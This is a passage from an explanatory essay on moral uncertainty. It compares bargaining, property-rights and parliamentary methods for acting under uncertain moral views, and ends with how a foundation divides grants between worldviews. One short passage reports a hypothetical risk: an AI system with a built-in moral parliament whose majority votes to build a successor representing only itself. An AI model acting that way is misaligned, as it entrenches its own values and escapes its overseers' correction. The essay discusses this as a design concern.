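| Give to reducing extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate decisions, then under the Nash formula she should toss a fair coin for each, which is worth 0 on average under both theories. If she treats them as one, she should let two die and give to reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 under both. This combination follows each theory on the decision with the higher stakes under that theory.

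The combined answer is clearly better, but Jenny could always consider a larger decision. Nobody can plan a whole life in one calculation, and any smaller grouping of choices seems arbitrary. MEC gives the same answer however Jenny groups her choices, provided both theories treat the issues as separate and the exchange rate between the theories stays fixed.

Because of this problem and the one about lotteries, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred MEC in 2019. They thought the best argument for bargaining was that it resists fanaticism better. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they instead call it an open question which approach is better.

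### Giving each theory property

Lloyd's own proposal, the property rights theory, replaces the negotiation with a market. Each theory's representative owns a share of the donor's resources equal to the donor's credence in that theory. She can spend her share, trade it or sign contracts with the other representatives. She is certain that her theory is true, and she cares how the others spend their shares as well as how she spends her own. The donor should do whatever the representatives would do after making all the deals they want.

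In Distribution the two representatives make no deal. The health representative owns 60 per cent of the budget and gives it to health, and the future's representative gives her 40 per cent to the future. The health theory's square-root utility makes no difference, because any other division would leave one of them with less than she already owns. Lloyd does have to assume, however, that neither theory is risk-seeking. If the health theory's utility were the *square* of its share, its representative would value her 60 per cent at 0.36 and a 60 per cent chance of the whole budget at 0.6. She would propose a lottery, and the future's representative, whose utility is linear, would have no reason to refuse.

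The theory reaches the 60–40 split easily because Lloyd builds the split into the starting point. He defends this by analogy with an economy, where a good initial distribution gives everyone a fair share and trade then makes people better off. But citizens can complain if they get less than their fair share, and it isn't obvious that a moral theory can. So Distribution by itself gives the theory little support, and stronger support has to come from the harder cases.

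### Trading working years for money

In Lloyd's Double Distribution, Kathleen has to decide what work to do and where to give her money. According to the future theory, the world needs more climate researchers like her, while according to the health theory, it needs more donations to global health.

To see how trade works here, suppose Kathleen has 40 working years ahead of her, no savings, and the banker's credences. After living costs, she can give away $30,000 for each year she spends in climate research and $60,000 for each year in software. On the future theory, a year of her research is worth as much as donating $120,000 to climate charities. The health representative owns 24 of the 40 years and the future's representative owns 16.

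| | Without trade | After trading ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Years in climate research | 16 | 26 |
| Years in software | 24 | 14 |
| Given to global health | $1.44 million | $1.62 million |
| Given to climate charities | $0.48 million | nothing |

The health representative trades ten of her years to the future's representative for all the money Kathleen earns in research. Health charities gain 180,000 dollars. The future's representative gives up 480,000 dollars of climate donations and gains ten years of research, which she values at 1.2 million dollars.

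Any trade of between 4 and 16 years would leave both representatives at least as well off as before, so Lloyd needs a rule for setting the price. He wants one that also works for theories that violate the VNM axioms, so he uses Position Maximin instead of the Nash formula. This rule considers only deals that both sides would accept and that no other deal improves on for everyone. For each representative, it scores a deal by the fraction of these deals that are no better for her, then picks the deal whose lowest score is highest. In effect, the representatives start from their favourite deals and lower their demands at the same rate until they meet. Kathleen's representatives meet at ten years, halfway between 4 and 16. The rule assumes a natural way to measure what they are trading, because counting in squared years would move the midpoint.

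Real careers are harder to divide. Suppose climate research takes only people who commit their whole career. The future's representative would then have to buy all 24 of the health representative's years. She can offer at most 40 years of research pay, or 1.2 million dollars, but the health representative can raise 1.44 million by refusing. Both therefore choose software, and Kathleen gives 1.44 million dollars to health and 0.96 million to climate charities.

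### Contracts over time

Representatives can also trade influence over one decision for influence over another. In one of Lloyd's examples, a donor with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now and will have 100 more later. She can buy D or E now, and E or F later. Each unit spent on D, E or F is worth 10, 2 or 1 respectively under the first theory, and 1, 2 or 10 under the second. If the representatives act alone, they spend 50 units on D, 100 on E and 50 on F, for a total value of 750 under each theory. If they agree to spend everything on D now and everything on F later, the total is 1,100 under each. Stakes can therefore affect spending even though the shares are fixed, because each representative can give up influence over the decision with less at stake under its theory for influence over the one with more.

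But the donor may change her mind between the two purchases. Lloyd doesn't want her bound by theories she no longer believes, so he asks what the representatives would have agreed to if she had always had her present credences and evidence. This can undo a contract meant as insurance. In another of his examples, there is a 20 per cent chance that a second 100 units will arrive. One representative gives up her say over today's money in return for a promise that about 75 of the later units will go to the good she prefers. If the units arrive, Lloyd works out the deal again as if everyone had known they were coming, and her preferred good gets only about 55. He sees no inconsistency, since each new choice calls for a new model, but the contract is poor insurance if it pays out less than promised once the units arrive.

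### Combining the market with Nash's formula

In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) proposed a similar approach, which he calls internal bargaining. He sorts cases by how the theories' aims are related. When the aims agree, no bargaining is needed, and when they are unrelated, as in Distribution, each theory's share is spent on its own aims. Trade becomes important when the aims conflict. In his example, one theory favours saving lives and the other favours reducing the population, but both rank relieving poverty nearly as high as their first choice. If each share went to its theory's first choice, the effects would cancel out, so the bargain is to spend both shares on relieving poverty instead.

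Plant thinks the deal might fail if one side had 1,000 pounds and the other had one pound, since the richer side could ignore the other. An all-or-nothing deal could fail for this reason, but the two sides could still agree to move one pound each to poverty relief. The gap between spending on saving lives and spending on reducing the population would stay the same, and poverty relief would gain two pounds.

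The two philosophers later collaborated on *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025), where their version is called Moral Marketplace Theory. It keeps the endowments proportional to credence but uses the Nash formula to choose between deals. The disagreement point is what happens when every representative spends her own share as she likes. Credence already determines the size of each share, so the formula does not count it again through exponents.

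Their main example is Jane, who is evenly split between a utilitarian theory on which creating happy people is good and an anti-natalist theory on which creating people is wrong. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or malaria nets. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions of her money spent on each, the utilitarian value is 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* and the anti-natalist value is −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*. Splitting the money equally between fertility treatment and contraception has a value of 0 on both theories. Spending it all on nets has a value of 3 on both, which gives the highest product of the two values, 3 × 3 = 9.

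The theory also handles unequal credences. If Jane has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism, its representative starts from a position worth 2 and the anti-natalist starts from −2. The formula then gives about 88 per cent of the money to nets and 12 per cent to fertility, the option utilitarianism ranks highest. Nothing goes to contraception, which would cancel out the fertility spending.

### Choices that money cannot split

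Most moral choices don't involve a budget. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of a flooding mine with ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it, but the rest drown. Using half the bricks on each shaft saves none of them, so a donor who divided her bricks by credence would do the worst thing on every theory.

In Lloyd's solution, each representative gets lottery tickets in proportion to the agent's credence in the theory she represents, and the winner of the draw makes the choice. Before the draw, the representatives can trade tickets and sign contracts. In the earlier Jackson case, the lottery between A and C has an expected value of 0.2 on one theory and −0.2 on the other, while B is worth 9 on both, so the representatives agree on B and cancel the draw. If a budget is divided into many small units and each has its own draw,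 each theory's share of the money will almost certainly be close to the agent's credence in it.

When the representatives can't agree, the lottery goes ahead, sometimes with disturbing results. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine someone who could stop a runaway trolley from killing two strangers by pushing a man in front of it. If she had 10 per cent credence that pushing him is right, the lottery would give her a 10 per cent chance of killing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive.

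Their alternative is to skip the lottery and take the option that would have had the best chance of winning. George is then safe. But when the representatives can't make a deal, this is the same as My Favourite Option and also ignores the stakes. Greaves's slides describe someone who is 90 per cent sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10 per cent sure that it is seriously wrong. She would eat meat nine times out of ten under the lottery and every time under the alternative. She can avoid this only if the representatives of the theory that opposes meat can offer something in exchange, such as influence over a later decision.

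### How much of a life to model

The property rights theory is complicated because, to settle one choice, the donor has to model every choice she has faced so far and include any deals about the future. Lloyd replies that MEC also becomes complicated when theories are hard to compare, and that the right account of moral uncertainty may be complex. He suggests that someone could work out a simpler procedure that gives roughly the same answers, but he doesn't provide one. Until someone does, a donor can use the theory with confidence only in simple cases.

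To settle how widely to draw a decision, Kaczmarek and colleagues say that an agent's options are the plans she is now able to decide on. Jenny can decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should treat them as one choice. She doesn't have to consider a complete plan for the rest of her life, because nobody can decide on one. They add that versions of MEC that normalise the theories' scores also depend on how widely the agent draws the decision.

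This gives a sensible boundary for Jenny, but it strangely makes the verdict depend on when she learns of each choice. If she had heard about the million dollars only after the emergency, she would have considered the emergency on its own. The two theories would then have been tied, and killing one person would have been as acceptable as letting two die.

### Would the representatives pay to learn the truth?

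A good account of moral uncertainty should explain why ethics is worth studying. Lloyd tests his property rights theory with an infallible oracle who will reveal, for a fee, which of two equally credible theories is true. The donor has 100 units to spend on X, Y or Z. Each unit spent on these is worth 10, 9 and −10 respectively on the first theory, and −10, 9 and 10 on the second. Without the oracle, the theories' representatives agree to buy 100 units of Y, worth 900 on either theory. After consulting the oracle, the donor will buy only X or only Z, for a value of 1,000 minus the fee. MEC and the property rights theory both recommend consulting the oracle if the fee is below 100.

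But they reach that figure in different ways. MEC takes into account the donor's doubt about what the oracle will say. Under the property rights theory, each representative is certain that the oracle will support her, and one of them must be wrong. In Distribution, this leads to different maximum fees. Under MEC, the donor would pay up to 160 units, since an oracle would raise the expected value from 340 to 500. The health representative would also pay up to 160, but the future's representative values the 60–40 split at only 260, so she would pay up to 240. At a fee of 200, only the future's representative would want to consult the oracle, so the two would have to bargain about that as well.

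Plant is less confident than Lloyd that bargaining can account for the value of moral study. He imagines a donor with 40 per cent credence in one theory and 60 per cent in another, who expects that more study will leave her evenly split. The first theory's representative would gain a tenth of the budget and the second's would lose it, so the first favours more study and the second opposes it. The example is a little odd, since a donor who can already predict where the arguments will lead should change her credences now. But it shows a real problem with bargaining, because the representatives treat study as a way of winning resources from each other, while the donor wants to find out which theory is true. Plant suggests adding some undecided representatives, who would have something to learn.

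### Should the shares ignore the stakes?

Suppose a donor moves half her credence from one theory to another that ranks everything the same way but on which a hundred times as much is at stake. This could change most of what she does under MEC, but it changes nothing under the property rights theory, because the share of the budget that moves to the second theory would be spent the same way as before.

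The same feature protects her from fanaticism. Plant compares two choices. In the first, she can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. In the second, she can save one life or convert someone to a religion that she thinks has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and on which a conversion is worth a billion lives. On MEC, the long shot is better in both choices, by an expected value of 1,000 lives to one. Plant thinks taking the long shot is reasonable in the first choice but a mistake in the second. If she divides her budget by credence, the religion gets a millionth of it, however much would be at stake if it were true.

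The market also limits how much morality can demand. Someone with 10 per cent credence in Singer's view of what the rich owe the poor would give roughly a tenth of her income, plus whatever her other theories recommend. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version offers less protection against high demands, because a theory with 1 per cent credence can still win if the other theory would lose far more from a breakdown in the talks. The other theory's representative would then have to accept almost any terms.

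Lloyd defends ignoring the stakes by arguing that they can't be compared across theories at all. His example uses two versions of utilitarianism, one that ranks outcomes by total happiness and one that ranks them by average happiness. Suppose the population grows from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halves. If a unit of total happiness on the first theory matters as much as a unit of average happiness on the second, the change matters 12 billion times more on the first theory than on the second. He finds this implausible, and argues that any other fixed exchange rate between the two units gives implausible results in some other case.

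People do seem to compare stakes across moral views, as when someone says that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. Lloyd reads this as a comparison within each of her views, in which stealing has moved closer to, say, murder on her own scale of wrongs. This reading is reasonable, but his conclusion is much more general. Even if total and average happiness have no common scale, other pairs of theories might, and Lloyd admits he has no decisive argument against this.

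He also argues that MEC is harder to justify for moral uncertainty than for factual uncertainty. Someone who bets on a die many times can expect her luck to even out, which is one reason to maximise expected value. But if a moral theory is wrong about one choice, it is wrong about every choice of the same kind, so a donor who follows it for a lifetime can't count on her mistakes to cancel out. This weakens one argument for MEC, but it doesn't show that shares should follow credence alone. If a donor thinks it may be possible to compare the theories' stakes, and that one theory's are much higher, she still has a reason to give that theory more than a share proportional to its credence.

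## An internal parliament deciding what to have for dinner

Kira is ordering one dish for dinner, and the moral theories she finds plausible disagree about which dishes she may eat. She can't divide the dish among them in proportion to her credence in each, as a donor might divide a budget. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a method for choices like this in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009). Kira would imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide.

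Bostrom had worked on the idea with his colleague Toby Ord, and presented it as a roughly right but incomplete metaphor. In his example, someone has 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates could give up their influence over most of her life in return for a say on the issue they care about most. She might then donate part of her income to research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, and otherwise live selfishly.

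Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found the idea of an internal parliament too vague to yield predictions, so they dropped the voting and formalised the bargaining. Newberry and Ord kept both the voting and the bargaining in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021).

### How the delegates vote

The agent first fills the seats. The simplest way is to give each value one delegate for each percentage point of credence the agent has in it. The delegates then negotiate. They may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Finally, each delegate casts one vote on each motion, and a lottery picks the winner. An option with 30 of the 100 votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting.

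The lottery gives a majority a reason to compromise. Suppose 60 delegates score option A at 10, B at 0 and C at 8, while the other 40 score A at 0, B at 10 and C at 8. If the option with the most votes always won, the 60 could insist on A. Under the lottery, if everyone votes for their favourite, the 60 can expect a score of 6 and the 40 a score of 4. Both sides do better by agreeing on C.

But a real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost nobody supports. Newberry and Ord therefore adopt a trick from Bostrom's post. The delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the agent then takes whichever option has the most votes. Real politicians would eventually notice, but the agent can stipulate that her imaginary delegates never do. The trick also protects George, the man in the earlier trolley case.

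### Pie, linguine or curry

Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Her credence is divided between three forms of utilitarianism, which differ over whose welfare counts, and a rule against ever eating pork:

| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
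| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

Under Human Welfare, even choosing the curry is wrong, because Kira must maximise human welfare and the pie would please her more. Vertebrate Welfare covers pigs but not clams, and Animal Welfare covers both.

Kira orders the pie under My Favourite Theory. She orders the linguine under My Favourite Option because it has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible, compared with 40 per cent for the pie and 30 per cent for the curry.

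To use MEC, Kira needs to know how each theory scores the meals, as well as which meals it permits. The three utilitarian theories can all use units of her pleasure. Suppose the curry gives her 0 units, the linguine 1 and the pie 2, while the pig's suffering subtracts 50 on the theories that count pigs and the clams' suffering subtracts 20 on the theory that counts clams. Leaving No Pork aside, the weighted scores are −18.4 for the pie, −1.2 for the linguine and 0 for the curry. No Pork counts only against the pie, so the curry wins whatever exchange rate Kira uses for that theory. She needs to be more careful in estimating the clams' suffering, because the linguine wins if it subtracts less than 8 units.

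Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry too. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie, the Animal Welfare delegates also strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry.

This prediction looks doubtful if the delegates can bargain only over the meal. The Human Welfare delegates like the curry least, so they will want something in return for giving up the pie. Suppose the No Pork delegates, who are indifferent between the other two dishes, start out supporting the curry. The pie then leads with 40 votes to 30 for each of the others. The No Pork delegates can offer to move their 20 votes to the linguine if 15 Human Welfare delegates switch to it from the pie. With the scores above, the deal raises Human Welfare's expected score from 1.1 to 1.15 and cuts the supposed chance of pie from 40 to 25 per cent. The linguine wins with 65 votes. To get the curry,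 the other delegates would probably have to offer Human Welfare something outside the meal, such as votes on how Kira spends her weekend.

Newberry and Ord also describe the rival rules as parliaments with different procedures. Under My Favourite Theory, the largest party has absolute power. My Favourite Option is a form of approval voting, in which delegates vote for every option they find permissible. MEC is range voting, in which delegates give each option a score and the highest total wins. Under the last two rules, delegates cannot make deals or vote tactically.

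### Straight lines and compromises

One of Newberry and Ord's arguments for a parliament is that it finds compromises that MEC misses. Suppose option A scores 10 on theory T1 and 1 on theory T2, while option B scores 1 on T1 and 10 on T2. Newberry and Ord plot the options on a graph, with T1's scores on one axis and T2's on the other. Under MEC, all the points on a straight line are equally good if the line's slope matches the agent's credences and the exchange rate between the theories. MEC selects the first option this line touches as it slides in from the top right. If the possible compromises are close to the line joining A and B, or below it, MEC will usually select A or B instead.

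Let *w* be T1's share of the total weight, once the agent has combined her credences with the exchange rate. Then A scores 1 + 9*w* and B scores 10 − 9*w*. A compromise worth 5 on both theories never scores highest, because the better of A and B always scores at least 5.5. A compromise worth 6 on both scores highest only if *w* is between 4/9 and 5/9, while one worth 8 on both does so for any *w* between 2/9 and 7/9. The argument therefore applies mainly to weak compromises.

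A parliament can reach the compromise, worth 6, more often. Suppose T1 has 70 delegates and T2 has 30, and they agree to move votes to the compromise in pairs, one from A and one from B. If the lottery draws a moved vote, T1 loses 4 points if the vote came from A and gains 5 if it came from B. The reverse is true for T2, so both expect to gain from each pair. After 30 pairs have moved, the compromise has 60 votes and A has 40. With this agreement, the compromise would win whenever each theory had more than a quarter of the seats.

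However, the T1 delegates are worse off for believing in the lottery. After the swaps, they expect a score of 7.6 but get 6. If they had known that the option with the most votes would win, they could have got 10.

The same deal fails for the compromise worth 5, because each theory would lose 5 points and gain only 4 from each pair of votes. Newberry and Ord have a strong intuition that even this compromise is more appropriate than A or B. But a coin toss between A and B is worth 5.5 on both theories, so delegates who maximise expected choiceworthiness would prefer the toss. Someone who shares the intuition needs a different constitution from the one Newberry and Ord prefer.

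### When delegates have no reason to unite

The delegates' false belief that a lottery will decide the vote can also lead to a terrible choice, as a commenter called Harras objected in the LessWrong thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* (2014). Suppose an agent has 9 per cent credence in each of ten theories and 10 per cent in an eleventh. Each of the ten favours a different option, but the differences between these options are trivial according to all ten. The eleventh favours option X, which is terrible according to the other ten. The 90 delegates who oppose X believe it has a 10 per cent chance however they divide their own votes, so they see no point in uniting, and X wins with 10 votes against 9 for each of the other options.

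Newberry and Ord say their parliament avoids the counting problem that My Favourite Theory faced, because delegates can vote as individuals. That works when all versions of a theory share the same favourite option, but not when their favourites differ slightly.

Vote trading also requires a second issue. The thread opens with an example that has only one decision. B is vastly better than A on one theory, but A is slightly better on another theory that the agent finds slightly more credible. The delegates have nothing to exchange, so A wins. One participant suggested that delegates should bargain before they know which decisions will come up, and another suggested adding dummy bills that the agent will never carry out.

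The agent could instead give extra seats to theories with more at stake. But *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that if context can adjust credences without limit, a class of methods will sometimes fail to prefer an option that is better on every theory.

### Cycles and bundles

Harras's problem disappears if the parliament only votes between two options at a time, but the majority's preferences can then be circular. Suppose three theories have a third of the seats each. The order from best to worst is A, B, C on one theory, B, C, A on another, and C, A, B on the last. A beats B by two to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. An agent with this parliament could lose money through a series of swaps, like the person with circular preferences in the argument for transitivity. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect and note that My Favourite Option has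 it too.

The parliament can also make a series of decisions that is worse on every theory than another available series. Suppose three theories again have equal seats, and the agent considers three proposals. Each proposal is worth 10 on a different theory and −1 on the other two. If the delegates vote on each proposal separately, they reject all three by two to one, which is worth 0 on every theory. Accepting all three would have been worth 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 on every theory.

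The delegates could find that deal if they considered all three proposals together. Newberry and Ord accept that bundling more decisions reduces the problem, and that a single vote on the agent's whole life would remove it. But 20 yes-or-no choices already have more than a million combinations, and a life contains far more choices than that. Newberry and Ord recommend convening the parliament for the decisions where common sense suggests it, such as those with serious moral stakes and clear options. This is practical, but decisions made in separate sessions can still combine badly. They acknowledge that problems like these push people towards MEC.

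### Threats and opening bids

In the LessWrong thread, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worried that a delegate might threaten to support an extremely bad policy unless the others gave her what she wanted. Bostrom wanted to stipulate that delegates don't use blackmail, but admitted he had no full specification of what this rules out. A further reply proposed replacing the delegates with a fixed algorithm, because intelligent negotiators would keep inventing new tactics.

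Delegates could also exaggerate. If a delegate's true support for a bill is 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, she can demand more in return for her vote by claiming that her support is 0. One commenter predicted that every delegate would therefore report only 0s and 1s. All trades would then be one vote for one vote, and the delegates who cared most about an issue would decide it.

Exaggeration is easier to rule out than threats. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* quotes MacAskill's point that theories aren't agents and can't hide their rankings, so a decision-maker who misreported a theory's ranking would only be deceiving herself. But a delegate can be completely honest about her preferences and still threaten the others.

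The problem could become permanent if someone built a parliament into an AI system, as *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) suggests. A majority of the delegates could vote to build a successor that represents only them. A participant in the same thread reported that two workshops had tried and failed to find a voting system that reliably prevents this.

The agent therefore has to choose a voting method, a way of setting the agenda and a list of forbidden tactics. Newberry and Ord concede that finding acceptable rules for all of this may be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal government.

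### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Newberry and Ord argue that it is nearly impossible to avoid fanaticism without making cyclic choices. They rely on a result from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead and Thomas develop that result further in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023).

God gives a dying woman a ticket that is certain to give her one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1 per cent less likely to work, and he repeats the offer each time she accepts. After 50,000 exchanges, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and she dies that night.

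Any way of ranking such gambles must have one of three unattractive properties:

- Recklessness: for any guaranteed prize, however good, and any chance, however tiny, there is some finite prize so large that the tiny chance of it is better.
- Timidity: at some point, a slight fall in the probability of winning outweighs any increase in the prize, however large.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

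If the ranking isn't timid, the devil can always make the next ticket better than the last by offering a large enough prize. If the ranking is also transitive, the final ticket must be better than the first, so the ranking is reckless.

Under expected value theory, timidity puts an upper limit on the value of any finite prize. Beckstead and Thomas think such a limit is implausible for many goods. Timidity can also make the best choice depend on events in remote parts of the universe that nobody can affect. Recklessness, given weak further assumptions, implies that any chance of an infinite reward is better than any certain finite reward. The main reason not to smoke might then be that a longer life improves your chance of being alive when someone discovers how to give you infinite value.

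Being almost certain that recklessness is wrong doesn't stop an agent from being reckless. Suppose the woman has 0.999 credence in a theory on which extra life is never worth more than 100 units, and 0.001 in a theory on which every extra year is worth one unit. On the theory without a limit, each exchange multiplies the ticket's expected value by 9.99. That theory has only a thousandth of the weight, but its contribution soon exceeds the most the other theory can contribute, so the weighted sum favours the final ticket over the first. Beckstead and Thomas use Harsanyi's theorem to show that, under its assumptions, any credence at all in a reckless theory makes the agent reckless.

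In a parliament of 1,000 delegates, the theory without a limit would have one vote, however many years the devil offered. The agent avoids fanaticism in this case but faces cyclic majorities in others. Newberry and Ord suggest that timid rules for moral uncertainty may be worth exploring. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) proposes non-fanatical ways of combining theories, modelled on rules for combining the welfare of a society's members. The trilemma still applies to any such rule once the options involve risk.

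*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, recommends setting formal decision theory aside when it produces paradoxes. That is a reasonable response to the devil's offer, but it leaves the agent without a general rule when the stakes are highest.

### A parliament in software

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a Moral Parliament Tool that lets users compare voting rules. Users fill the parliament's seats with worldviews, which combine moral theories with attitudes to risk, and the parliament divides a budget among up to 19 invented charitable projects. For each worldview, the user rates from 0 to 1 how much various things matter, such as the welfare of shrimp or of people not yet born. For each project, the user sets who benefits, how large the benefits would be and how likely the project is to succeed or backfire.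 The tool combines these inputs into a score for each project under each worldview.

As a demonstration, Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. Guided by a 2019 survey, the modellers gave two-thirds of the seats to various kinds of utilitarian. They offered the parliament three projects each in global health and development, animal welfare, and reducing global catastrophic risks.

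| Rule | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Global catastrophic risks |
| MEC | AI risk and shrimp welfare |
| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A spread across causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread |

Some of this variation comes from the way the tool implements the rules. *Metanormative Methods* explains that, under ranked choice voting, delegates rank single projects instead of ways of dividing the budget. The tool repeatedly eliminates the project with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes until one project has a majority, and that project receives the whole budget. Under approval voting, delegates vote on ways of dividing the budget, and each approves any division worth at least 80 per cent as much to her as her ideal one. The tool also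 assumes by default that value grows with the square root of the money. A delegate who cares about only one project will therefore approve any division that gives it at least 64 per cent of the money, since √0.64 = 0.8. The square-root assumption generally favours spreading money across projects, but Rethink Priorities found the same broad pattern without diminishing returns.

In this tool, plurality voting, which Newberry and Ord use for the final count, would usually give the same result as My Favourite Theory. Each worldview tends to have its own ideal division of the budget, so delegates from different worldviews rarely vote for the same one. Harras's problem could therefore be common when a parliament votes on a budget.

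The Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining gave similar results because the delegates rarely found a deal. If two delegates have 100 dollars each and returns are constant, pooling the money on a compromise benefits both only if each thinks the compromise is more than half as good per dollar as her own favourite. Few projects pass that test for both a delegate who cares mainly about animals and one who cares mainly about future people. The tool can't model deals over time, so it may understate how much the delegates could gain from bargaining.

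Assumptions about the facts also affected the results. The Cassandra Fund is a hypothetical project that raises public awareness of existential threats. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, it did badly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities assumed the fund's benefits were about ten times larger, the fund did well under MEC and Nash bargaining, but still not under approval voting. Larger benefits to future generations don't raise the project's score on a worldview that counts only people alive today, so they can't win over that worldview's delegates.

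## A foundation that divides its money between worldviews

Coefficient Giving divides a real budget much as Rethink Priorities' parliament divides a hypothetical one. The organisation, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises wealthy donors and makes grants with their money. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), mostly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its staff find several views about what matters plausible, and these views favour very different causes. The staff put large sums behind each view, a policy they call worldview diversification.

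### From an essay to separate budgets

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), the organisation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These are a mix of beliefs about facts, morals and method, and he thought they might be impossible to settle.

His clearest example compares people with chickens. At the time, about 100 dollars given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets, prevented the loss of one year of human life. His organisation estimated that a dollar spent on campaigns aimed at food companies spared over 200 hens from cages. Karnofsky supposed that this made each hen's life 25 per cent better for two years, which is equivalent to about 100 hen-years per dollar. If a hen's year matters as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good as the nets. If a person's year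 matters 100 times as much, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good, and if hens don't matter at all, the campaigns do none. The two causes do equal good only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen-years, and he thought the true ratio was unlikely to be so close to that figure.

At first, staff funded each cause until extra money seemed to achieve much less, or until they could clearly do better elsewhere. By 2018 they planned to divide the capital into buckets, each with its own standard for judging grants. The main buckets would serve the long-term future, people in the next few decades, and both people and animals in that period. Staff expected at least half the money to go to the long-term future and about a tenth to "straightforward charity", meaning programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

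Separate buckets also let the foundation take rare opportunities. Suppose it has $100 million to divide between chickens and people, and values a chicken's year at 0.5 per cent of a human year. Campaigns for chickens improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, which is worth 5 human-years. The usual health grant improves one human-year for $500, so a maximiser spends everything on the chicken campaigns. Then someone offers a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human-years for $1 million. At 2 human-years per dollar, this is 1,000 times better than the usual health grant but still worse than the chicken campaigns, so a maximiser turns it down. The foundation's staff saw a strong intuitive case for funding it, because it offers a huge gain on one worldview for a modest loss on the other.

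In Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement of the policy, the organisation describes four worldviews:

- Global Health and Wellbeing gives priority to measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people.
- Global Catastrophic Risk focuses on preventing unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm.
- Scientific and Technological Progress favours improvements in discovery and innovation that build on one another.
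- The Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to animals.

Coefficient generally allocates money by how credible it finds each worldview, though it has no precise formula. This approach resembles Lloyd's property rights theory, in which each moral theory starts with a share equal to the donor's credence in it.

The spending categories don't exactly match the four worldviews. Grants for people and farm animals totalled over $400 million combined in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). Grants for technical research on AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

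The commitments to GiveWell's recommendations have grown faster still. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving promised $175 million for the following year, a little over a tenth of its planned giving (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). Seven months later it raised the sum to $1 billion, and said the main reason was that it expected much more funding in future (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). If its other plans had stayed the same, this would have raised GiveWell's share of the year's commitments from about a tenth to about two-fifths. In November 2026 Otis Reid put the total for 2026–2028 at $4.5 billion (*$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). The share of a year's money that goes to one worldview can evidently change a great deal without any change in credence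 in that worldview.

### Which arguments would move a maximiser?

Karnofsky begins with the case against his own policy. A philanthropist who fails to do any good doesn't go bankrupt, so she has less reason than an investor to avoid risk. If one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1 per cent chance that it is right could justify giving it all the money.

His main reply is that returns diminish. He guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. Putting all the money into the best one does 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while putting a tenth into each does 5 + 9 = 14.

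A maximiser would agree to spread the money, but not equally. If every tenfold increase in money doubles the good, she does best by giving the leading worldview ten times as much as each of the others. It then gets about 53 per cent of the budget, and the total rises to 15.7 units. The split depends heavily on the size of the lead, and if the best worldview were 100 times as good as the others, she would give it nearly 99 per cent. Karnofsky accepts that a lead of several orders of magnitude would probably defeat the argument, and his own figures for hens imply leads of 100 or more on any view that takes hens fairly seriously.

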